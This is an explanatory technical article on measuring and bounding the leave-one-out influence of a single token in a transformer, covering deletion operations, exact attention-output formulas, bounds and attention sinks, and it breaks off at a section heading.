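# The leave-one-out influence of a single token in a transformer: measuring it and bounding it

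## What does it mean to leave one token out of a transformer's context?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its context is the tokens it has taken in so far. The leave-one-out influence of a token is the change in a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, when you delete that token and keep the rest. People compute it to find which parts of a prompt an answer depended on. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) mentions applications such as crediting sources, finding context that a system can drop, and detecting some poisoning attacks, where someone plants text in a document to steer the model.

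The idea is older than its use on transformers. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words from trained networks, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They tested the erasure of whole words on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, using film-review sentences labelled for sentiment. In their most accurate model, "masterpiece" had the highest importance score. Some scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without the word. The most negative score was for "revelatory", in an unfavourable review that called a film flat but praised one performance.

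To compute a number from the definition, we have to choose which quantity to measure and which operation counts as deleting the token. The operation is the harder choice. At least five operations are called deletion, and they can give very different results on the same prompt.

### From tokens to a prediction

A context of n tokens has positions 1 to n. At each position t, the model keeps a vector x_t, the hidden state, which starts as a learned vector for the token there. A stack of layers then updates the hidden states. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately using two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them.

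Attention runs in several heads side by side. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query q_t, a key k_t and a value vector v_t. To update position t, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position j it may see:

s_j = q_t · k_j / √d_h

Here s_j is the attention score and d_h is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

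a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The head's attention output is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

o = Σ_j a_j v_j

Both a_j and o are defined for a single query in one head of one layer, and we omit the query, head and layer indices when they are clear from context.

A learned matrix, the output projection W_O, maps o back to the size of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to x_t. The feed-forward layer adds its output in the same way. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it. The attention part adds exactly a sum of one term W_O o per head, where each head has its own block of W_O, so we can ask what a change in one head does to the stream. Go and Park (2026) write out this sum in *PeekKV*. Most current models normalise the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each part of a layer, while older ones such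 as BERT do so after. At the end, the model normalises the last position's hidden state once more, multiplies it by a matrix to get one number per vocabulary entry, and applies a softmax to get probabilities.

Language models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets position t attend only to positions up to t. Later tokens therefore can't alter earlier states, so a system can store the keys and values it has computed in a KV cache and reuse them. The model fills this cache while processing the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then adds one key and one value per head for each token it generates.

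In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions. If no later query attends to a token in any head of any layer, that token can't affect anything beyond its own position.

### Where to measure the change

The smallest scale at which to measure a token's influence is a single head's output. Suppose a query sees three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let their values be plain numbers, 1, 4 and 2. The output is 2.1. If the middle token is removed and the other two weights are renormalised (rescaled to sum to 1), they become about 0.71 and 0.29. The output falls to about 1.29, so the middle token's influence on this head is about −0.81. An exact formula gives this change from the removed token's weight a_j, its value v_j and the original output o. Recent work on shrinking the KV cache relies on this formula. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*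 (2026) calls the change the leave-one-out deletion effect, while Go and Park call it the output perturbation. Both methods score the change after the output projection, where it enters the residual stream.

The effect can also be measured one step later, in the hidden state. A change in o reaches it through the residual addition, the normalisation and the feed-forward layer, any of which can enlarge or shrink the change. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) compares a layer's output at one position with and without another token's contribution. It uses cosine distance, which measures changes in direction but not in length.

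Users of a model mostly care about the answer. Here the usual quantity is the log-probability of a fixed answer: let the model generate an answer once from the full prompt, hold that text constant, and sum the log-probabilities of its tokens with and without the deleted token in the prompt. If the model wrote a new answer after each deletion, the two texts could differ in wording and length and there would be little to compare. Liaw and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question about a colour. Deleting that passage lowered the log-probability of the original answer more than deleting any other. (The units were whole passages. The definition is the same for a single token.)

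The sign of the result can depend on which answer one chooses to measure. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave eight models a record such as "Duration = 12 hours", followed by an update that set the duration to 18 and referred back to the earlier unit. Hiding the old record raised the log-probability of the new value relative to the old one in all eight models, by 7 to 23 nats (units of natural logarithm) compared with hiding equally many irrelevant tokens. In seven of the eight, however, the log-probability of the new answer itself fell, and that of the old answer fell further. Six models gave fewer complete answers with the old record hidden, some because they left out the unit and others because they failed to stop.

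The same example also shows the difference between local and total influence. Local influence is the change in one attention output from removing a token there while holding all inputs to that layer fixed. Total influence is the change in the network's final output from removing the token everywhere and recomputing all later states. Suppose the model is about to write the unit of the current duration. Its query can attend to the token "hours" in the old record, which is the direct path. There may also be a relay path, in which tokens in the later phrase about the earlier unit attended to "hours" several layers earlier and the query gets some of that information from their hidden states. A local measurement at the final query misses the relay path because it holds those hidden states fixed.

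### Five operations called deletion

The most literal way to leave a token out is to cut it from the input and run the model on what remains. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) lists this as "slice out". Cutting closes both the direct and the relay path, since no position has access to the token. It also shifts every later token one position earlier. If the cut is made in the text rather than in the token sequence, the tokenizer may split the characters around the gap differently, changing more than one token.

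Masking the token at every layer blocks the same two paths without changing the other tokens' positions. Liaw and colleagues implement it by multiplying exp(s_j) by zero in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, in all heads and layers. The token then contributes nothing to the first layer's outputs at later positions. The hidden states there don't depend on it, so neither do the keys and values that the second layer computes from them, and the same argument applies to each subsequent layer. The masked token still has a hidden state, but nothing attends to it. At every layer, the other tokens' hidden states equal those from a run on the shortened prompt in which these tokens keep their original position numbers. This requires every query to have some other token to attend to, such as the marker at the start of the sequence, since otherwise the softmax would have no tokens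 to distribute its weights over.

The mask must cover the whole network to leave a token out. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses "attention knockout", which sets the attention score to minus infinity in only one head of one layer. The weight there drops to zero and the others renormalise, exactly as in full masking, but the token's information can still get through the other heads. Knockout therefore tests a single connection, which suits Wahba and colleagues' question of how much a given head matters for a given word.

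The KV cache grows with the context, so serving systems save memory by evicting some of the stored keys and values. Methods differ in how they pick the entries to evict, but according to *MomentKV* (2026) they all then renormalise attention over the entries that remain. This closes the direct path for every query after the eviction. The relay path stays open, because the model had already computed keys and values for the tokens that followed while the evicted token was still visible. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem when erasing a misleading passage from a prompt that the model has already processed. Dropping only the passage's own cache entries can fail completely. Exact erasure requires recomputing everything after the passage, but the causal mask keeps the entries before it valid.

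The effect of an eviction also depends on its timing. If the user's question was already in the prompt during prefill, the question's tokens have attended to the evicted token and can pass on information from it. Eviction also doesn't always close the whole direct path. In many models several heads share one set of keys and values, and PeekKV chooses which tokens to keep separately for each such group, so a token can be evicted from one group and kept in another. Some newer models mix attention with layers that combine information from earlier tokens into a running state. Zhou and colleagues could hide records only in the full-attention layers of one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, so whatever the other layers had absorbed remained.

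Zeroing sets the token's weight to zero without rescaling the rest. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does the equivalent by setting the token's value vector to zero and leaving all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. In the three-token example, the output falls to 0.9, an influence of −1.2, compared with −0.81 under renormalised deletion. The gap would be wider if all three values were 2, because renormalised deletion would change nothing while zeroing would lower the output from 2 to 1.4. Zeroing measures how much the token added to the sum, whereas renormalised deletion measures how the average changes when the token's weight is redistributed to the others. Zeroing blocks the token's content only at the layer where it is applied. The token's key still counts in the softmax, which lowers the other tokens' weights, and any information that earlier layers passed from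 the token to other positions remains.

The paper argues for zeroing because removing a token from a layer's input changes the queries and keys, and hence the whole attention pattern, so the comparison would be between two different patterns. This is a fair reason if the aim is to describe the mixing in the original run, but a weaker one if the aim is to know what would have happened without the token, since that includes the change in the attention pattern.

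The last option is to replace the token with another, such as the mask token used to train models like BERT. The substitute can then affect the output through the same paths as the original did, so the result compares two tokens and depends on the choice of substitute. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that a fixed replacement, such as a vector of zeros, makes the scores misleading because it produces input unlike anything in the training data. They average over likely replacement tokens instead.

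| Operation | Direct path | Relay path | Other weights renormalise? | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting from the text | closed | closed | yes | move up by one |
| Masking at every layer | closed | closed | yes | kept |
| Eviction after prefill | closed for later queries | open | yes | usually kept |
| Zeroing in one layer | content blocked there, key still competes | open | no | kept |
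| Replacing with one other token | substitute takes it over | substitute takes it over | the substitute gets a weight of its own | kept |

### Why cutting and masking differ

Cutting and masking both remove every trace of the token, so any difference between them comes from position. Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so shuffling the keys together with their values leaves o unchanged. Models have to add position in some other way, and many current ones use the rotary encoding introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates pair i at position t by the angle t·θ_i. These rotations affect the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their angles, so the score between a query at t and a key at j depends only on their content and the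 distance t − j. Value vectors are not rotated, and *RoVE* (2026) describes the value path as "position-blind".

Deleting the token at position c brings every query after c one position closer to every key before c, while tokens on the same side of the gap keep their distance. In every head that uses the encoding, this changes the attention scores for those pairs, and therefore the attention weights, even though the remaining tokens are the same. Masking the token instead leaves all distances unchanged.

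Su and colleagues set θ_i = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d_h). With 128 entries per key, moving one position turns the fastest pair of entries by a full radian, about 57 degrees, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. If a query and a key both have length 1 and point the same way in the fastest pair's plane before rotation, that plane adds cos 2 = −0.42 to their dot product at distance two and cos 1 = 0.54 at distance one. In the slowest planes, the same change in distance makes practically no difference. Cutting a token should therefore most disturb heads that pick out tokens at an exact short distance across the gap, and only slightly disturb heads that match on content over long stretches.

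In older models that add a position vector to each token's embedding, cutting a token changes the later tokens' queries, keys and values as well as their distances from earlier tokens. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, distinguish masking from cutting because masking leaves the position embeddings unchanged.

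### How far apart the results come out

Zhou and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison on recent models. They built 600 histories in which a fact changes, such as who created a comic-book character, and asked a question about the time before the change. Answering it takes a chain of two to four facts, and the operations removed old records that the chain needed. They removed whole records, which surely leave more information in later states than a single token would.

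| Correct answers about the earlier state | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 88.2% | 85.8% | 97.0% |
| Records hidden after prefill | 74.0% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Records dropped after prefill, remaining entries moved together | 74.0% | 81.3% | 82.2% |
| Records hidden, later states rebuilt at their old positions | 32.7% | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| Records cut from the text, the rest processed afresh | 33.5% | 60.0% | 41.3% |

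Hiding records after prefill is equivalent to eviction, and rebuilding the later states is equivalent to masking at every layer. In both cases the final question has no access to the records and all positions are the same. The only difference is whether the model computed the later states with access to the records, so the gap of 20 to 41 points measures the relay path. Position has little effect here. Moving the remaining entries together changes accuracy by about a point at most, and accuracy with cutting is within four points of accuracy with masking in each model. However, these are totals over 600 questions, and individual answers may well have flipped in both directions.

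The relay path helped on one kind of question but hurt on questions about the current state, because the later states also carried the outdated fact. Rebuilding raised accuracy on these questions from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. Scoring the old records by eviction alone would have underestimated both how much they helped on the first kind of question and how much they hurt on the second.

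The best comparison of replacement methods is an older one by Hase and colleagues, who trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy dropped with each method. They took a smaller drop as a sign that the damaged input looked less strange to the model. Masking and the mask token did best. Cutting tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse than masking, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and averaging over likely replacements, which Kim and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues then retested every method except averaging, which takes a lot of computation, on a BERT model that had also been trained on inputs with missing tokens. The differences almost disappeared. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from the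 models' unfamiliarity with damaged text, which should be a far smaller problem when a long prompt loses a single token.

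## How much does one attention layer's output change when a token is deleted?

If the query, keys and values of an attention head stay fixed, we can use algebra to calculate exactly how deleting a token changes the head's output, without running the model again.

### Deriving the exact change

Write e_i = exp(s_i) for the weight of token i before normalisation, and Z for the sum of e_i over all the tokens that the query sees, so that a_i = e_i / Z. Deleting token j takes e_j out of this sum and leaves every other e_i alone. The new sum is Z − e_j = Z(1 − a_j), so the new weight of each remaining token i is

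a_i / (1 − a_j)

All the remaining weights grow by the same factor. If the deleted token had a weight of 0.3, the factor is 1/0.7, an increase of about 43 per cent. The deleted token's weight therefore goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. A near-copy of the deleted token gets no extra share, although it may already have had a high weight because its key is similar.

The division requires a_j < 1. Go and Park point out that this always holds for a token before the query, because under the causal mask a query also attends to its own position, and softmax gives that position positive weight. On a computer, 1 − a_j can still round to zero, so their code clamps it to at least 10⁻⁶.

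To get the new output, which we can call o′, take token j's term out of the old output and rescale what is left:

o′ = (o − a_j v_j) / (1 − a_j)

Subtracting o gives the change:

o′ − o = [a_j / (1 − a_j)] (o − v_j)

People working on KV cache eviction have derived this formula several times. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves it for the length of the change and uses it to pick which token to drop when the cache is full. It criticizes earlier methods for ranking tokens by attention alone, although a head's output also depends on the value vectors. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the change as a vector and mentions that equivalent forms had appeared before. Go and Park trace the algebra to *CAOTE*.

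There is a second way to write the change, which I find easier to interpret than the first.

 The original output is itself a mixture of the deleted token's value and the output without it, o = a_j v_j + (1 − a_j) o′. Rearranging gives

o′ − o = a_j (o′ − v_j)

The output o lies on the line segment between v_j and o′, and deleting the token moves it to o′, a distance of a_j times the segment's length. Deletion therefore changes a head's output only if the head attends to the token and the token's value differs from the average of the rest. *CommitKV* (2026) separates the same two factors, as attention mass and value contrast, and extends the formula to a group of tokens by using the group's total weight and weighted mean value.

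The difference between a token's value vector and the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values matters more than the vector's size. Deleting a token with a very large value vector does not change the head's output if that average is the same vector.

A token's influence stays bounded as its attention weight approaches 1, even though the factor a_j / (1 − a_j) in the first form grows without limit. The factor is about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01, 1 at a weight of 0.5 and 99 at a weight of 0.99. But a heavily attended token also pulls the output towards its own value, so o − v_j is only 1 − a_j times as large as o′ − v_j, which cancels the denominator. At a weight of 0.99, the kind of weight the first token sometimes gets, deleting the token moves the output by 99 per cent of the distance between v_j and o′.

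The formula is exact only for fixed inputs. Masking a token at every layer meets this condition in the first layer, because no earlier layer could have changed the other tokens' hidden states. From the second layer on, those states have changed, and so have the queries, keys and values computed from them. Cutting the token from the text shifts the positions of later tokens, which breaks the condition even in the first layer of a model with rotary encoding. *ACCT* (2026), which uses the same formula to train a system for transferring context between language models, states this limit explicitly.

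### A worked example

Suppose a query sees three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output is

o = 0.5 (1, 0) + 0.3 (0, 1) + 0.2 (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.5)

Deleting the first token rescales the other two weights from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, so the new output is 0.6 (0, 1) + 0.4 (1, 1) = (0.4, 1). The output changes by (−0.3, 0.5), which has length √0.34 ≈ 0.58. The formula gives the same answer, since the factor 0.5/0.5 is 1 and o − v_1 = (−0.3, 0.5).

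| Deleted token | Weight a_j | a_j / (1 − a_j) | o − v_j | Output without it | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0.4, 1) | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | (0.7, −0.5) | (1, 0.29) | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | (−0.3, −0.5) | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.15 |

The values of tokens 1 and 3 are equally far from the output, at a distance of 0.58. Deleting token 1 has four times the effect of deleting token 3, although its weight is only two and a half times as large. Token 2's value is the farthest from the output, at 0.86, but deleting it has less effect than deleting token 1 because its weight is lower.

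Here the order of influence matches the order of the attention weights, but this depends on the values. If token 1's value were (0.4, 1), the average of the other two values under their new weights, deleting that token would not change the output, even though it has half the attention. Tokens 2 and 3 would then have influences of 0.17 and 0.15.

### What renormalisation contributes

Zeroing a token without rescaling the other weights changes the output by −a_j v_j. In the example, these changes have lengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.28. Token 3 looks almost as influential as token 2, but under renormalised deletion it has less than half of token 2's influence.

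Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SpargeAttention2*, split the error of sparse attention, which skips some tokens to save computation, into a dropped part and a rescaling part. For one deleted token, their split becomes

o − o′ = a_j v_j − a_j o′

The first term is the deleted token's contribution. The second comes from scaling up the other tokens' contributions to make up for the lost attention weight. For token 1 in the example, the first term is (0.5, 0) and the second is (−0.2, −0.5), and their sum is (0.3, −0.5). This is the change from the table with its sign reversed, because the error is the old output minus the new one.

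Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the split to explain why sparse attention works better after training. In their example, a head keeps only its first token, and training sharpens the weights from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both parts of the error shrink, and the total error halves if the values stay the same. In general, though, the sizes of the two parts are a poor guide to the size of their sum. If all the value vectors are long and nearly equal, both parts are large but almost cancel.

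*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) derives a condition for when rescaling reduces the change in output. Applied to a single token, it implies that renormalised deletion changes the output less than zeroing does if v_j is closer to o′ than to the zero vector, and more if it is farther away. In the example, only token 3's value vector is closer to o′. For tokens 1 and 2, rescaling increases the change from 0.5 to 0.58 and from 0.3 to 0.37, respectively.

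Adding the same vector b to every value shifts the change under zeroing by −a_j b but leaves the change under renormalised deletion the same, because b appears in both o and v_j and cancels. In the example, adding (3, 3) to all three values makes the lengths of the changes under zeroing 2.5, 1.5 and 1.13, close to the 5 : 3 : 2 ratio of the attention weights. When the values share a large enough component, zeroing gives little information beyond the attention weights.

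This case can arise in practice because some models add a fixed bias vector to every value. The attention weights sum to 1, so the output includes the full bias whichever tokens the head attends to, and it seems wrong to credit any one token with a share of it. Zeroing a token's weight also makes the weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal operation.

### How large the change can be

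Sometimes we want a limit on the change without knowing every value vector or every score. The attention weights themselves need no inequality. The total variation distance between two sets of weights is half the sum of the absolute differences, or equivalently the amount of weight that has to move to turn one into the other. Deleting token j removes a_j from one place and adds the same amount across the others, so the distance is

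½ [a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i a_j / (1 − a_j)] = ½ (a_j + a_j) = a_j

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this for heads that keep only their k highest-scoring tokens, but the proof doesn't depend on which tokens are removed. The paper also shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights relative to the old, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals −log(1 − a_j). When a_j is small, this is also close to a_j. The divergence of the old weights relative to the new is infinite, because the new weights give the deleted token a probability of zero.

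For the output, start from the second form of the formula. The length of the change is a_j times the distance between v_j and o′. Since o′ is an average of the other tokens' values, it can't be farther from v_j than the farthest of them. Hence

‖o′ − o‖ ≤ a_j · max_i ‖v_i − v_j‖ ≤ a_j D

where D is the largest distance between any two value vectors. The first inequality becomes an equality only when all the other visible tokens have the same value. Softmax gives each of them some weight, so a single value that differs pulls the average closer to v_j or off to one side. With all the others equal, D is the distance from v_j to their common value, and the second inequality becomes an equality too.

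If we know only that no value vector is longer than B, then D is at most 2B and the change is at most 2B a_j. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) shows that two tokens with opposite values of length B reach this limit. That arrangement is rather special. If many tokens instead have values of length B at right angles to each other, and the tokens other than j share the remaining weight equally, then o′ is close to zero, its distance from v_j is close to B, and the change is about B a_j, half the limit.

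Tzachristas and colleagues offer another bound, which uses the spread of the values around the output instead of the largest distance. For one token it is

‖o′ − o‖ ≤ √[a_j / (1 − a_j)] · √[Σ_i a_i ‖v_i − o‖²]

The sum is the variance of the values under the attention weights. Equality again requires all the other tokens to have the same value. Because the bound includes a factor of roughly the square root of a_j, it is usually weak for tokens with small weights. It can be tighter than the bound that uses D for heavily attended tokens, or when one distant value with hardly any attention makes D large.

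| Deleted token | Exact change | a_j times largest distance from v_j | Variance bound | 2B a_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

In the example, the variance bound is tightest for token 1, and the distance bound is tightest for the other two. The bound from vector length alone is more than twice the exact change in every row.

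All of these bounds take the attention weight as given. We can also bound the weight, using the logit spread S, which is the largest minus the smallest score that the query gives to the n tokens it sees. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by e_j gives

a_j / (1 − a_j) = 1 / Σ_{i≠j} exp(s_i − s_j) ≤ e^S / (n − 1)

because none of the n − 1 other scores can be more than S below s_j. Equality holds when token j has the highest score and all the others share the lowest one. By the same reasoning, the ratio is at least e^(−S) / (n − 1), which it reaches when token j has the lowest score and all the others share the highest. In the example, e^S is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the ratio must lie between 0.2 and 1.25. The actual ratios are 0.25, 0.43 and 1.

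Tzachristas and colleagues have a related bound for dropping the lowest-scoring tokens. If the lowest-scoring token is at least Δ below every other token, its weight is at most 1 / [1 + (n − 1) e^Δ]. For an arbitrary token the worst case runs the other way, with that token S above all the rest, and replacing Δ by −S gives the limit

a_j ≤ 1 / [1 + (n − 1) e^(−S)]

The spread bound weakens quickly as the spread S grows, because it depends on S exponentially. With 1,001 visible tokens and a spread of 3, the ratio a_j / (1 − a_j) is at most 0.02. At a spread of 10 the limit is 22, which allows a single token to take 96 per cent of the attention. The bound is of little use once S passes log(n − 1), which is about 6.9 for 1,001 tokens and 11.5 for 100,001. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) has the same exponential in a bound on how a prompt's influence fades, and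 reports that it makes the bound uninformative at the lengths measured.

Much of the problem comes from the minimum score, because a single irrelevant token with an extremely low score can make S large while hardly affecting any of the weights. Computing a_j directly is better if the scores are available.

### From one head to the residual stream

Because the output projection W_O is linear, the change that reaches the residual stream is exactly W_O (o′ − o). The projection can change the tokens' relative influence. If it keeps only the first coordinate in the example, deleting token 1 changes the stream by −0.3 and deleting token 2 changes it by +0.3. The two tokens then have equal influence, although their effects on the head's output were 0.58 and 0.37.

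Deleting the token from every head in the layer adds up the separate changes:

Σ_h [a_j^h / (1 − a_j^h)] W_O^h (o^h − v_j^h)

where h labels the head. By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most the sum of the lengths, with equality when all the nonzero changes point in the same direction. If one head changes the stream by −0.3 and another by +0.3 along the same axis, the total change is zero, while the lengths add up to 0.6.

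Go and Park use the sum of lengths to score tokens within a group of heads that share keys and values. They note that a low score guarantees a small change, since the change can't be longer than the score. The change may still be small when the score is high, because the heads may cancel each other. Computing the exact length of the change would require an extra matrix for each pair of heads in the group and multiply the computation per token by the group's size.

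Applying even a single head's projection separately to each token would take a lot of computation. Go and Park avoid this by computing the matrix G = W_Oᵀ W_O once per head and using ‖W_O z‖² = zᵀ G z, where z = o − v_j. This gives the same result in exact arithmetic and, in their measurements, made scoring 6.7 times faster for 1,024 tokens and 12.4 times faster for 16,384.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skim and Skip*, replace the exact calculation with a looser bound, which they use to discard text and image tokens in a retrieval system. They bound the effect of the projection by its spectral norm σ, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector:

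‖W_O (o′ − o)‖ ≤ σ · [a_j / (1 − a_j)] · (‖o‖ + ‖v_j‖)

They then bound the lengths of o and v_j using the hidden states that enter the layer. This takes little compute and gives a valid bound, but replacing ‖o − v_j‖ with ‖o‖ + ‖v_j‖ discards the value contrast, which they had just identified as a factor in a token's influence. A token whose value equals the average of the rest has no effect on the head but still gets a positive score. For token 3 in the example, with σ = 1, the bound is 0.57 and the exact change is 0.15. Their final score also includes twice the length of the value bias, which could be left out because the bias cancels in o − v_j.

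The formula so far covers one query, but a token in a long prompt affects the output at many later positions, and a single score has to combine these effects. Go and Park use only the position of the first answer token that carries content rather than formatting. DropKV sums the squared changes over a window of queries, so a few queries with large changes can dominate the score. *ACCT* divides each squared change by the squared length of the original output o (plus a small constant to prevent division by zero), then averages over heads and queries. The division makes heads with long and short outputs comparable, but it also makes the score depend again on any vector b shared by all the values, because adding b to every value changes the length of o without changing the effect of deletion.

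### Deleting a token by degrees

Liaw and colleagues estimate the effect of deletion from derivatives at the full prompt, for which they need a way to remove a token gradually. They multiply its unnormalised weight e_j by 1 − w, so that w = 0 keeps the token and w = 1 masks it. For one head with fixed inputs, the output becomes

o(w) = (o − a_j w v_j) / (1 − a_j w)

This is the formula for full deletion with a_j w in place of a_j. The change is therefore

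o(w) − o = [a_j w / (1 − a_j w)] (o − v_j) = (o − v_j) [a_j w + (a_j w)² + (a_j w)³ + …]

As w increases, the output keeps moving in the same direction, but at an increasing rate. Removing the first half of a token's unnormalised weight therefore changes the output less than removing the second half. For token 1 in the example, w = 0.5 gives a change of length 0.19, about a third of the full 0.58.

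The gradient at w = 0 gives only the first term, a_j (o − v_j), while full deletion gives [a_j / (1 − a_j)] (o − v_j). The gradient is therefore 1 − a_j times the full effect. It understates the effect by 1 per cent when the attention weight a_j is 0.01 and by 90 per cent when it is 0.9. In a single head, this is why local linear approximations can underestimate the effect of deletion, as Liaw and colleagues warn.

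The error also distorts comparisons between tokens, because it is largest for those with the most attention. In the example, the gradient predicts changes of 0.29, 0.26 and 0.12. The predictions for tokens 1 and 2 are almost equal, although the exact influence of token 1 is more than one and a half times that of token 2.

Adding more terms helps at a rate that depends on the weight. The first N terms capture a share 1 − a_j^N of the full change. Four terms, the most that Liaw and colleagues used in their experiment, give 94 per cent of it at a weight of 0.5 but only 34 per cent at a weight of 0.9. (Their series is for the whole network, where later layers add terms of their own, so these percentages don't carry over directly.)

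There are other ways to fade a token out, and Liaw and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which to use. One could scale the token's weight after the softmax and leave the other weights alone. The change in output would then be −w a_j v_j, which is linear in w, so the gradient would predict the endpoint exactly. However, that endpoint is zeroing the token's weight without renormalising the others, which differs from renormalised deletion.

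One could also lower the token's score. *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026) uses a lemma to correct attention weights after one key changes. The lemma shows that adding δ to token j's score divides every other weight by 1 + a_j (e^δ − 1). Setting e^δ = 1 − w gives exactly the partial deletion above. The gradient with respect to the score is a_j (v_j − o), the same vector as before with the opposite sign. But full deletion requires δ = −∞, so there is no finite step over which to extrapolate the gradient.

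For a single head the remedy is simply to divide by 1 − a_j. Wahba and colleagues do this when they estimate how much blocking a head's attention would lower the score of a predicted word, known as its logit. Let G_i be the derivative of the logit with respect to the attention weight on token i, and let Ḡ be the average of these derivatives under the attention weights. For one blocked token, their estimate of the drop is

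a_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − a_j)

Subtracting Ḡ accounts for the weight that moves to the other tokens, and the denominator for renormalisation. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output, then G_j = g · v_j and Ḡ = g · o, so the estimate equals −g · (o′ − o). It therefore uses the exact change in the head's output and approximates only the logit's response to that change, which is nonlinear because of the normalisation before the logit.

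## Why can deleting the first token change so much?

In most trained language models, the first token of the context gets far more attention than its content could explain. Often this token is only a marker placed at the start of every text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such tokens attention sinks. Deleting a sink redistributes its attention weight among the other tokens, which can change a head's output a great deal even if the sink itself added almost nothing to that output.

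### Where sinks appear

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker in a typical prompt. They also found that the heads giving the marker an average weight of at least 0.8 made up 46 per cent of all heads in the 8B model of the same family, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, find such attention sinks mainly in the middle of the network, from about 20 to 85 per cent of its depth.

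Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while later tokens get averages of values that partly cancel. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B without a start marker, the first layer's attention output had a length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 sixty-four positions later. Early feed-forward layers turn this difference into a few enormous entries in the first token's hidden state. These entries dominate after normalisation, so the first token has nearly the same key in every prompt, and a head can learn queries that match it.

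In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98 per cent of the tokens developed the enormous entries when placed first, but they rarely did so at later positions. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of one early feed-forward layer at the first token of Llama 3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared from every layer.

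### Why a sink's value vector tends to be small

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can't give every token a low weight. Its output can be close to zero only if the weighted values cancel or if most of the weight goes to a token with a small value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so attending to the marker in effect switches the head off.

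Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, calculate how much weight this takes. Suppose the sink's value vector has length at most c₀, while every other value extends at least c₁ in some shared direction. For the output to be no longer than δ, the sink's weight must be at least

(c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

If the sink's value is zero, its weight must be at least 0.9 to keep the output to at most a tenth of c₁.

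For some tasks, softmax attention needs a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a model that must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. As the error of a one-layer softmax model goes to zero, its attention to the first token approaches 1 wherever there is no trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the same task exactly without a sink.

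### Deleting a sink with a weight of 0.9

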